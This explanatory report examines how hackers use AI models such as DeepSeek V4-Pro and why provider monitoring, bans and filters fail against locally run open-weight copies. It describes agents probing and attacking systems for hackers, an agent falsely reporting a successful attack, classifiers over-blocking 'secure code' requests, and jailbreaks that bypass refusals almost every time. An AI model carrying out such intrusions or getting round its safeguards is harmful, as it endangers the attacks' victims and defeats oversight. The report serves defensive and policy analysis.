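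Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious. It says they block a "safety margin" of harmless or only slightly risky requests to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones, and that this margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The Context (2026) reported that Matt Suiche, a security specialist at the start-up Tolmo, told TechCrunch that merely asking for "secure code" could trigger a switch. A programmer who asks for secure code is trying to prevent attacks, so this kind of mistake hinders defensive work.

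Anthropic said in its launch announcement that early data showed no switch in more than 95% of Fable sessions, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). That figure covers all users, including people who use the model to write letters or plan holidays. Security staff probably see far more switches, because much of their ordinary work resembles what the classifiers look for.

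OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, the first model it rated as "Critical" for hacking ability. It first gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access to Daybreak members later. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI warned that the checks could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to security.

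Some evidence suggests that such limits discourage misuse. In the hacking cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. But Fable had been public for less than three of those nine months, and few people had access to Mythos.

A better test came when Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills for its own model. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

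## Why can't monitoring and bans reach a model running on the user's own machine?

Monitoring and bans work because a provider's servers handle every request. A hacker who downloads a model's weights and runs them locally sends those servers nothing, so the provider has no requests to read and no account to close. The only controls that come with the download are the model's refusal training, which the hacker can weaken, and the terms of its licence, which the hacker can ignore.

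Hackers can also use open-weight models on machines that belong to neither them nor the developer. Another company may host the weights, or someone may run a copy at home and leave it open to strangers on the internet. The table compares these cases with running a model on the hacker's own machine.

| Control | User's own machine | Another company's hosting | Server left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | No account exists | The host can close its own accounts | Usually no accounts |
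| Input and output filters | None, unless the user adds them | The host decides | None, unless the owner adds them |
| Logs | On the user's disk | On the host's servers | On the owner's disk, if anywhere |
| Updates | The user can refuse them | The host decides | The owner can refuse them |
| Withdrawal of the model | The copy keeps working | The host can stop offering it | The copy works until the owner removes it |
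| Refusal training | Remains, but the user can weaken it | Remains, unless the host has weakened it | Remains, unless the owner has weakened it |
| Licence | Applies, but is hard to enforce | Applies, and the host can add its own terms | Applies to the owner, who may not know who is using the model |

### What the developer can still do

If DeepSeek learned that a hacker was running V4-Pro on a private server, it could not cut off the hacker's access or filter the requests, because a downloaded copy works without contacting DeepSeek. NVIDIA (2026), which publishes a compressed version of V4-Pro for download, tells users that they are responsible for adding guardrails before they use it. Hackers have no reason to add them, though a bank might well do so.

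The software that runs the model may keep a log, but the log stays on the hacker's machine. This also makes refusal training less effective, because the hacker can keep rewording a refused request without anyone else seeing the failed attempts. A hosted service could see those attempts and might detect the misuse.

A company that hosts its model can fix a weakness for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. If DeepSeek trained a stricter version of V4-Pro, hackers could keep using the old file. They would have a reason to switch only if the new version were also better at their work.

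DeepSeek could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which is a significant barrier to many casual users, according to the safety report. But a determined group could look for a copy posted elsewhere or use one it had already saved. DeepSeek would also struggle to get reposted copies taken down on copyright grounds, because it released the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone redistribute them.

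A licence could forbid hacking, although the MIT License doesn't. Such a ban might influence companies that care about their reputation or fear a lawsuit, but it would probably make little difference to people who are already breaking the law, especially if their own government supports them.

The remaining control is refusal training, which should make an unaltered copy refuse about as often on a private server as on a host that adds no filters. But whoever holds the weights can weaken this training, and the safety report says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, also calls them "relatively easy to remove". According to the safety report, many users won't have the skill or motive to do this, but highly motivated attackers are a concern.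 State-linked groups are clearly among them. Researchers are working on safeguards designed to survive release, but the safety report found little evidence of how well these prevent misuse in practice.

The safety report warns that attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, without the closed model's provider seeing. In February 2026, it estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. If the gap is similar for hacking, the abilities that closed providers now guard most carefully could be available without monitoring within about a year.

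### When another company hosts the model

A company that hosts an open-weight model can use almost all the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI use, but it may have little commercial reason to do so. It would have to pay for reviewers and the extra computing power that filters need, while competing largely on price with other companies that host the same model. NVIDIA (2026), whose trial service offers V4-Pro, tells users that they are responsible for complying with the law. This may give NVIDIA grounds to act against a hacker, but it doesn't help the company find one.

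A ban by one host also achieves less than a ban by the developer of a closed model. After a ban from Claude, a hacker has to get back in through a new account or a reseller, or settle for a different model. If one host bans the hacker from V4-Pro, they can use the same model through another host with looser controls, or download it.

When hackers use a model hosted by another company, their queries pass through systems they don't control. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on Russian state malware that queried a model through Hugging Face's API. Hugging Face could in principle have logged or blocked those queries. If the hackers had run the model on their own server, no outside company could have done either.

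### Servers that strangers can use

Some people who run models on their own computers also make those models available to everyone else, often without meaning to. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but owners can open it to the internet, and many do so without requiring a password. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project between the security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were online only intermittently, and 36% appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

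A stranger who finds an unprotected server can use its model without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS thinks this would suit attackers who need a lot of text, such as spam or phishing messages (which trick people into revealing passwords). Almost half the servers also had models listed as able to use tools. An attacker might be able to use these models to take actions on the internet that appear to come from the owner's home or office.

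The servers are probably much less useful for difficult hacking than V4-Pro, which has more than a hundred times as many weights as their most common models, which had between 8 and 14 billion. The most popular model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, none of them from DeepSeek. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used standard instructions meant to remove the model's safety limits, but the researchers could not see every server's instructions.

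Nobody is well placed to police these machines. A cloud company can disable a server it rents out, but often no company has that control over a computer in someone's home. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network used by 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on how it classified them. The owner could check the logs or close the connection, but may not know that anyone else is using the model.

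### What it costs to run V4-Pro

Running a model locally gives a hacker privacy, but hosted services are usually cheaper. DeepSeek offered V4-Pro both ways. It published the weights and also listed a price for using the model through its API, where it replaced V4-Pro in September.

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores the model's "experts", the parts it uses selectively for each token, at four bits (half a byte) per parameter, and most of the rest at eight bits (one byte). The model must therefore need between 0.8 and 1.6 terabytes of memory, and the total should be near the bottom of that range because the experts make up most of the model. PromptCost's *DeepSeek V4 Released April 2026*, an unofficial guide, gives the download size as 865 gigabytes, which fits the estimate.

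Nvidia's compressed version of the model runs across eight specialised chips in the company's instructions, and Nvidia tested it on its B200 chips. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, at about 180 gigabytes each, which is enough for the weights and the text the model is working on. Compression reduced performance only slightly in Nvidia's tests. On hard tasks that involve running commands on a computer, the compressed version scored 50.7%, compared with 51.4% for the version it was made from.

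Buying eight of these chips would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, so renting is more realistic for most groups. Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $32 an hour.

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed peak rates for the hosted model of $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. Input that DeepSeek's servers had recently processed and cached cost $0.044 per million. All three rates were half as much outside peak hours, which roughly match the working day in Beijing, so a hacker there could save money by running an agent overnight.

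Suppose a hacking campaign uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. The input is much larger because agent frameworks typically send much of the earlier conversation back to the model at each step, so a lot of the input may qualify for the cache price.

| Option | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| API at peak, nothing cached | 100 × $1.32 + 10 × $3.96 | $171.60 |
| API at peak, 90% of input cached | 90 × $0.044 + 10 × $1.32 + 10 × $3.96 | $56.76 |
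| API off-peak, 90% of input cached | Half the line above | $28.38 |
| Eight rented chips for eight hours | 8 × 8 × $4 | $256 |
| Eight rented chips for 30 days | 8 × 720 × $4 | $23,040 |

The API is cheaper for a single campaign, but if the work fits into one day, renting a server costs at most a few hundred dollars. A group that wanted a server available all month would have to run about 134 campaigns of this size before renting became cheaper than the API at its highest price, or about 406 with 90% of the input cached. The group would also need someone to set up the software and keep it working.

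Running a smaller model privately costs less. V4-Flash is a 160-gigabyte download, so two B200s could run it comfortably for $8 an hour, at the same assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour.

State-linked groups can probably afford any of these options, so cost alone is unlikely to keep them on a hosted API. Renting a cloud machine isn't completely private, though. The cloud company doesn't normally read what its customers ask a model, but it has their account and payment details and can switch off the machine if the police or a victim complains.

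### Making the victim pay

Hackers can avoid both the cost and the rental account by running a model on computers they have already broken into. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 that it had seen attackers put open-weight models on victims' cloud systems. It suspects the attackers were UNC6508, a China-linked group that spies on academic, medical and military research institutions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) says this kept the attackers' requests away from the monitoring on commercial APIs, but does not name the models. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as saying that UNC6508 was also researching AI tools, "including using open models locally".

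Google's report also describes a different group with alleged links to China, which used Gemini to design a tool to automate the early stages of an intrusion. Google disabled the assets connected to the project, and the group never got beyond trying to build the tool. No AI provider could have disabled the models the other hackers used on their victims' cloud systems, because no provider was running them.

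The victim may still notice. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) advises organisations to trace any unexplained computing to a known project and user. At the assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, running V4-Pro would add $768 a day to the victim's bill. A small charity would probably spot that quickly, but a research institute that already uses many such chips might not. Some of UNC6508's earlier intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

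### What investigators lose

Without provider logs, it is also harder to reconstruct an attack afterwards. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could trace the hackers' accounts and targets through its own logs. If the same hackers had used a local model, investigators would have had to piece the attacks together from the victims' networks. Those could show when an intruder arrived, but little about the planning or the targets not yet attacked. Organisations that did not know they were victims might never have received a warning.

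Providers can also use their records to study hackers as a group. Anthropic found that, among the accounts it banned, the growth in higher-risk users was concentrated in some of the most harmful activities, including stealing stored passwords and moving through a victim's network. Nobody can study people who run models privately this way. If the most capable hackers left Claude for local models, Anthropic's figures might improve while the threat got worse.

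Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than those using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the Chinese developers don't report criminal misuse of their products. Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, believes this helps hackers avoid the authorities' attention. Lee thinks TeamT5's study shows how easily AI could change who can "see" an attacker.

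Lee also discusses a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, which the Israeli security firm Dream investigated. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack by AI agents but did not name a source.

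This case shows how hard it can be to identify a model from the victim's side. It is weaker support for Lee's point about Chinese developers, because the model may not have been Chinese. Lee's argument is also mainly about disclosure, which is a separate problem from running models locally. If hackers use a Chinese company's hosted API, the company may have detailed logs and not share them, which a reporting law or an agreement between governments could change. If the hackers run the model themselves, no company has logs to share. An investigator in Taipei may be unable to get logs in either case.

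Hackers who run their own model still need other infrastructure to reach their victims, and the authorities can target that. Lee describes how the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a relay in August 2026. Contractors whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military had built both. The scanning platform's many machines reported to central domains, which the authorities could have seized even if the hackers had run an AI model locally.

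The hackers' own servers can be an even better source of evidence. TeamT5's findings rest partly on scripts and logs from hackers' operations, and an agent framework may save the instructions it received and the actions it took. Its settings can show where it sent each request, and therefore whether a hacker used a hosted API or a local copy. A server with no model files and too little memory for a large model suggests that the model ran somewhere else. But investigators usually have to wait for a mistake, such as a server left unprotected, and the hackers may have deleted or changed some files by then.

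## Did the hackers actually run DeepSeek on their own machines?

Researchers have published details of three toolkits in which Chinese-speaking hackers used DeepSeek, and none contains clear evidence that the model ran on the hackers' own hardware. One hacker sent requests straight to DeepSeek's official API. A system called SecFlow could use either that API or a private relay. Files from a campaign run through Hong Kong show that DeepSeek was used, but not how the requests reached it.

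Some attackers run open-weight models privately, and Google has seen such models on victims' cloud systems. But the known examples involve models other than DeepSeek, unnamed models or work other than hacking. Nobody can monitor a downloaded copy of DeepSeek, but this doesn't explain how the hackers in the best-documented case avoided being stopped.

### The hacker in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published the clearest case in July 2026. It involves a hacker who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan, lives in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai and claims to be a security researcher. Unit 42 describes the hacker as an opportunist and does not link the campaign to the Chinese government.

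The hacker sent orders through the messaging app Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework that used DeepSeek as its model. While carrying out one order, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home folder. This exposed the whole folder to the open internet, including API keys, target lists, exploit scripts and session logs.

The framework was configured to send its requests to DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek's servers therefore handled the requests, and the company could have linked them to an account through the API key.

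The hacker sent requests from two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, through another firm's relay, but sent requests to DeepSeek and to Alibaba's Qwen service directly. Unit 42 thinks the relay was meant to make the hacker harder to trace. If so, the hacker worried more about Anthropic and OpenAI than about DeepSeek. But neither American company offers its models in China, so the hacker may have needed a relay just to get access.

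One log covers a session on 7 May 2026. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the hacker after the initial task. DeepSeek first tried a flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 copies online and identified one as vulnerable, but could not break in because of how the owner had set it up. It then compared ten families of software, searched for published exploit code and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office work.

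A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. DeepSeek sampled about 100 and probed about 40 of them. Most did not respond. Three ran vulnerable versions, but DeepSeek could not exploit them because the parts it needed required a login.

Unit 42 says the model did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. That seems generous for a search that ended with about 40 version checks, which a simple script could have done. Unit 42's argument that the attack only narrowly failed is more convincing. The model had checked a tiny fraction of the systems on the list, and a longer run might well have found one that didn't require a login.

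All the damage Unit 42 confirmed came from the hacker's manual work. The hacker used ordinary scanning tools and scripts to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. The hacker also attacked a Malaysian government body over several days. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and automated attacks, and there may have been more, because the hacker had deleted one list.

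In *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, Poireault (2026) says the hacker used DeepSeek to orchestrate attacks on Asian organisations. That description fits the attempts on 7 May, but not the thefts.

DeepSeek could have learned a lot from the May session. The log includes the model's comments on search results, exploit code and version numbers, so the framework must have sent that material to DeepSeek's servers. Anyone reviewing the whole exchange would have seen an account being used to choose a flaw, partly for the number of systems it might affect, and then try it on strangers' machines. An authorised security test would normally have a named client and a fixed list of systems.

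Unit 42 does not report whether DeepSeek ever flagged the account. The published log shows no interruption by the company before the recovered data ends. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had disabled an account it believed was part of the same campaign.

### Anthropic's program with DeepSeek's model

Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (July 2026) describes a more damaging campaign. In June the firm was tracing servers connected to known malware when it found an unprotected folder on a machine in Hong Kong. The folder held 2,431 files, including stolen source code, attack notes in Simplified Chinese and hundreds of files of AI output.

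The hackers had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two Taiwanese companies. They had also scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries and copied web pages belonging to two American local governments, apparently for phishing. Hunt.io thinks the hackers were based in China but does not name a group.

The files show that Claude Code and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were used together between 8 and 12 June. Hunt.io calls this a "two-model split", in which Claude Code carried out the work and DeepSeek did the reasoning. But Claude Code is only the agent framework, and DeepSeek could have made every decision behind the work Hunt.io attributes to Claude Code. The report shows that Anthropic's program was used, but not that any request reached an Anthropic model.

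This affects which company could have noticed the attacks. Hunt.io compares the campaign with the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but those hackers sent their requests to Claude, and Anthropic detected them. If the Hong Kong hackers used the Claude Code program without the Claude model, Anthropic's classifiers had no requests to check, and banning the hackers from Claude would not have stopped them.

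Hunt.io does not say how Claude Code reached DeepSeek, so the hackers could have run the model themselves. The server had tools for scanning networks, finding flaws in code and controlling infected machines, but Hunt.io's list of its services does not include a model server. This is only weak evidence that the hackers didn't run DeepSeek themselves, because a model server that accepts requests only from its own machine would not show up in an outside scan, and the model could have been on one of the twelve other servers that Hunt.io linked to this one.

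V4-Pro's size is a better reason for doubt, because Hunt.io mentions no hardware that could run it. The hosted API would probably also have been cheaper for five days of work. The hackers therefore most likely used a service hosted by DeepSeek or another company, but the published files don't prove it.

### SecFlow and the private relay

In September, Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) described a separate campaign with different servers, tools and targets. The operator, who used the name Nie, had left five folders open to the internet. One held SecFlow, a system that turned a short objective into tasks for several AI agents, which shared files and built on one another's findings.

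The worst confirmed break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. Nie took 822 account records from its office system, along with some health documents containing patient information. The campaign also reached a university's campus-card system and the data behind a Chinese education platform's AI assistants. Other targets included an archive of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. The AI agents organised much of this work, but the break-ins used familiar methods such as published exploit code and leaked passwords.

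SecFlow's settings offered five combinations of model, client program and route:

| Model named in the settings | Client program | Where requests went |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude agent client | Nie's private relay |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen Code | Nie's private relay |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude agent client | Nie's private relay |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen Code | DeepSeek's official API |
| Qwen | Qwen Code | Alibaba's hosted service |

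Nie could therefore use DeepSeek's official API, as the Zhuhai hacker did. The settings also pair a Claude client with a model labelled DeepSeek, which makes it more plausible that the Hong Kong hackers had a similar setup. But the settings show only which routes were available. Hunt.io does not report how many requests went through each one, so we don't know how often Nie used the official API.

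The evidence also does not show where the DeepSeek relay sent requests. It may have sent them to DeepSeek through one or more accounts, to another company that hosts the model, or to a machine that Nie controlled, which would count as running the model locally. Nie could also have labeled a different model as DeepSeek, since a relay's operator can choose the label.

There are some reasons to suspect a hosted service. Another address on the same internet domain, which was named after ChatGPT, ran Sub2API, a program that pools several subscriptions or API keys and shares them through a single address. If the Claude relay did provide Claude, it must have connected to a hosted service, because Claude is a closed model. Someone who ran relays to other companies' models may well have done the same for DeepSeek. But this is a guess based on Nie's habits, and confirming it would require the relay's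 settings or a host's logs.

If the relay did lead to DeepSeek, the company would still have received the requests, but perhaps through several accounts. A host that looked for patterns across accounts would have been more likely to connect them. In one case, an agent wrongly reported that an attack had worked, and other agents then ran more than 27 follow-up tests, which all failed. A long run of failed attacks on the same target could attract attention even if no single request did.

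A fourth toolkit can't be added to the count. According to CyberScoop, Dream uncovered the July attack on Taiwan's government through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files but could not determine which model the attackers had used. The archive was 160 megabytes, too small to contain V4-Pro, which is more than 5,000 times larger. The attackers could have kept a copy of the model elsewhere or used a hosted API.

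### Signs of local running

Google suspects that UNC6508 ran open-weight models on its victims' cloud systems. This is still the best evidence that hackers linked to China run models without relying on an AI provider, although the models may not have included DeepSeek.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) refers more directly to DeepSeek. It describes how OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish internal status reports on "cyber special operations", which were campaigns to spread propaganda and harass critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one status report, 300 people were doing this work in the user's province.

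According to these status reports, the teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate text and write posts, mostly with open-weight models that they ran locally. Teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, according to one monthly report.

OpenAI could not confirm the user's claim. It is fairly credible because the user seems to have been writing for colleagues rather than the public, and OpenAI matched several of the user's other claims to real activity online. A police force would also have an obvious reason to keep such work off a foreign company's servers. But officials may exaggerate their use of fashionable technology in reports to their superiors, and "experimented" could mean a single trial. The teams were mainly running propaganda and harassment campaigns, so the claim is weak evidence of how hackers use DeepSeek to break into networks.

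OpenAI learned about the local models only because the user was also a ChatGPT customer. It would not have found out this way about someone who never used a monitored service, so running models locally is probably more common than the published cases suggest.

Some reports are too vague to count either way. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine a phishing system they wanted to run on DeepSeek. The accounts may belong to the hackers whom OpenAI (2025) accused of using AI for phishing while targeting Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Running the system on DeepSeek could mean downloading the model or paying for the API, and the report that they wanted to do so doesn't show that they did.

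Malware can also use a local model. In August 2025, researchers at the security firm ESET discovered PromptLock, ransomware (malware that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment). According to CyberScoop, it used a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to help it search, steal and encrypt files.

PromptLock seems to have been an experiment. Notebookcheck reported no sign of anyone using it against victims and said one of its features looked unfinished. It also noted that the malware could contact a model on a server elsewhere instead of running one on the victim's computer. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* describes its test setup, a virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and eight processor cores, as more than a standard computer offers. Many victims' machines might therefore struggle to run the model.

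The security company Dreadnode has built prototype malware that uses a model already on the victim's computer instead of bringing its own, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Some new Windows PCs come with a suitable model. Both examples show that malware can work without a provider, but neither is evidence of what Chinese hackers do.

Malware that uses an open-weight model doesn't necessarily run it locally, either. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* gives the example of LameHug, which uses a version of Qwen to help it steal data. LameHug sends its requests to Hugging Face's hosted service, so a company could see them.

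Attackers have also used models on strangers' unprotected servers. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an automated attack tool that relied on such a server for its decisions in June 2026. Clark's team at the security firm Sysdig could observe the server and captured the tool's instructions. The tool requested at least seven models by name, including a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with about eight billion parameters.

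The operator appeared to be in India and attacked only practice systems, so Clark could not rule out a legitimate purpose for the tool itself. Between March and May, Zenity Labs caught three other operators using its decoy servers to power attack tools or similar software. No AI provider was monitoring these operators, but they depended on whatever models and hardware a stranger had left online.

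### Careless hackers may not be typical

All three DeepSeek toolkits became public because the operators left files open to the internet. These operators may be less careful than most hackers, and planning attacks through an account with an AI company is also rather careless. A disciplined group that ran its own model would probably secure its servers too, so researchers would be less likely to find its files. The published cases may therefore overstate how often hackers use hosted services.

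The three operators also have no known connection to Grimfengxi, Huapi or Teleboyi, the groups TeamT5 said used or probably used DeepSeek. Neither Unit 42 nor Hunt.io tied its case to any named state-linked group. NDTV's story does not cover how Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi accessed the model, although the logs TeamT5 obtained might show it.

Two of the operators attacked targets inside China. The Zhuhai hacker aimed automated attacks at Chinese systems, and Nie stole records from a Beijing district government. Hackers working for the Chinese state would not normally do this, so the two may be criminals, freelancers, or perhaps contractors with a sideline. State-linked groups often have more money and stronger reasons for secrecy, so they might be more willing to pay for a private server.

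Of the three cases, only the Zhuhai case firmly establishes how the model was accessed, which was through DeepSeek. That is enough to show that a hacker who uses an open-weight model is sometimes within a provider's reach, but three cases are too few to estimate what share of hackers use DeepSeek's API.

### Impossible controls and unused controls

When a hacker uses DeepSeek and no company intervenes, the hacker may be running a downloaded copy, which makes provider-side controls impossible. Or a company may be hosting the model and can see the hacker's requests and account, but has not stopped the misuse.

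DeepSeek was such a host during the Zhuhai session. It could have checked the requests as they arrived, reviewed them later or closed the account. It is unclear from the evidence why the session went ahead. DeepSeek may not have been looking for hackers, or it may have had a filter that missed this session. It may also have banned the account later without announcing it. Lee complains that Chinese developers do not report criminal misuse, and without such reports outsiders can't tell whether a company bans hackers quietly or never bans them.

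The other two cases are less clear. If Nie used SecFlow's official DeepSeek route, DeepSeek could have monitored those requests, but outsiders don't know who could have monitored the ones that went through the relay. In the Hong Kong case, a hosted service is more likely, but the host could have been DeepSeek or another company.

DeepSeek's openness made no direct difference in the Zhuhai case, although press reports that call it "open-source" can give the impression that openness is what lets hackers escape detection. The hacker could have done the same thing if DeepSeek had never released its weights but had run its API in the same way. A closed model would be just as easy to misuse if its host didn't monitor how people used it.

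Openness would matter more if DeepSeek started to monitor its API closely, because hackers who lost access could switch hosts or download the weights. How many would do so probably depends on their resources. The Zhuhai hacker apparently worked alone, and Unit 42 thinks the model was narrowing its targets to save on computing. A hacker like that might struggle to pay for a server that could run V4-Pro, and might settle for a weaker model or a host with looser rules. Better monitoring would probably catch or slow down some of the hackers who now use DeepSeek's API openly, but the best-funded groups could get around it.

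## What controls does DeepSeek have, and how weak are they when tested?

DeepSeek forbids hacking in its terms, reserves the right to monitor users and close their accounts, and has described an automatic filter for harmful conversations. Its models also refuse most openly malicious requests, but users can easily get around these refusals. When researchers tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API in May 2026, it refused every harmful request they stated plainly, but answered nearly all of them when the researchers used simple tricks.

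### What DeepSeek's terms allow it to do

Under terms of use updated in March 2026, DeepSeek asks new users to register with an email address or an account from another company, and it can restrict anyone it suspects of giving false information (DeepSeek, 2026). Anthropic sometimes requires proof of identity, which is a stricter check.

DeepSeek forbids users from breaking into networks, probing systems for weaknesses without permission or spreading malware. It can review their behaviour with risk filters and a database of the features of illegal content. It can warn rule-breakers, restrict or close their accounts and stop them from registering again. It says that if it suspects a crime, it will keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. On paper, these powers are close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

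The API has additional terms, dated January 2025, in which DeepSeek (2025) describes it as a "neutral, basic" service that cannot determine what people use it for. The terms make developers who build on the API responsible for policing their own users. That may work when a bank offers its customers a chatbot, but it does nothing about the Zhuhai hacker, who used the API directly, with no business in between to police that use.

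DeepSeek also tells API customers not to share their keys, and its general terms forbid reselling access without permission. A relay that sold access to pooled DeepSeek accounts would break these rules, so the company would have grounds to close the accounts if it noticed them.

Under its terms, DeepSeek can close an API account without notice and announce the closure. The terms don't show how often it uses these powers.

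### A keyword list and a second model

DeepSeek described its filter in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on R1, its earlier reasoning model. The company calls the filter a risk control system and says it runs on the official DeepSeek services. After each exchange, software checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If any match, it sends the message and R1's reply to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. DeepSeek-V3 judges whether the reply breaks any of the standards, and the system then decides whether to retract the reply. One standard forbids advice on cybercrime, including hacking and stealing information.

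DeepSeek tested the filter with 1,120 questions on 28 kinds of harm, half in Chinese and half in English. It had also collected 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's refusal training, and it then combined these with the questions. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with a bypass |
|---|---|---|
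| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 was by far the easiest of these models to trick without the filter, but with it R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to the bypasses than any of the American models. The American models' results include whatever filters their developers use. Someone who downloads R1 gets the version without the filter, whose rate of unsafe answers was 85.9%.

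The filter did better against bypass attempts than against plain questions. R1 and the filter together rejected 87.3% of the bypass attempts outright, compared with 27.3% of the plain questions. The wording of the bypasses may have matched the keyword list, which would have sent more of those conversations to review. A hacker who wrote a new bypass without the usual phrases might therefore succeed more often than these figures suggest. The published results also don't separate hacking from other illegal activity, such as drug dealing and gambling.

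DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to add a similar filter. It says open models are weak under attack partly because locally deployed copies lack one. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek rates R1's safety as "moderate" on its own and "superior" with the filter. It also warns that further training could weaken a public model's built-in protections.

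### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the first major US government test in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models on harmful requests, including phishing and malware.

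CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than using the companies' APIs, so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the result. The result applies best to a hacker with a private copy, and much less to one who used DeepSeek's hosted service.

In the same evaluation, CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. That test measures the risk that an attacker will hijack a DeepSeek customer's agent, not how well DeepSeek's controls stop customers from attacking other people.

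CAISI tested DeepSeek again in April 2026, this time evaluating V4-Pro. Its report, published in May (CAISI, 2026), covers the model's ability and cost but not its refusals. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the most direct test of V4-Pro's safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used DeepSeek's official API to send requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. V4-Pro refused all the direct requests, but three kinds of bypass succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every category.

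One of the bypasses was already public. Someone had written it for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have blocked it on its own servers for every API user, without retraining the model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 4.3% that DeepSeek reported for R1. The company may not apply the filter to its API, it may have changed the filter since, or the filter may have missed these bypasses. In these tests, the API added very little protection beyond the model's own refusals. The researchers tested only V4-Pro, so their figures don't show how an American model would have responded to the same bypasses.

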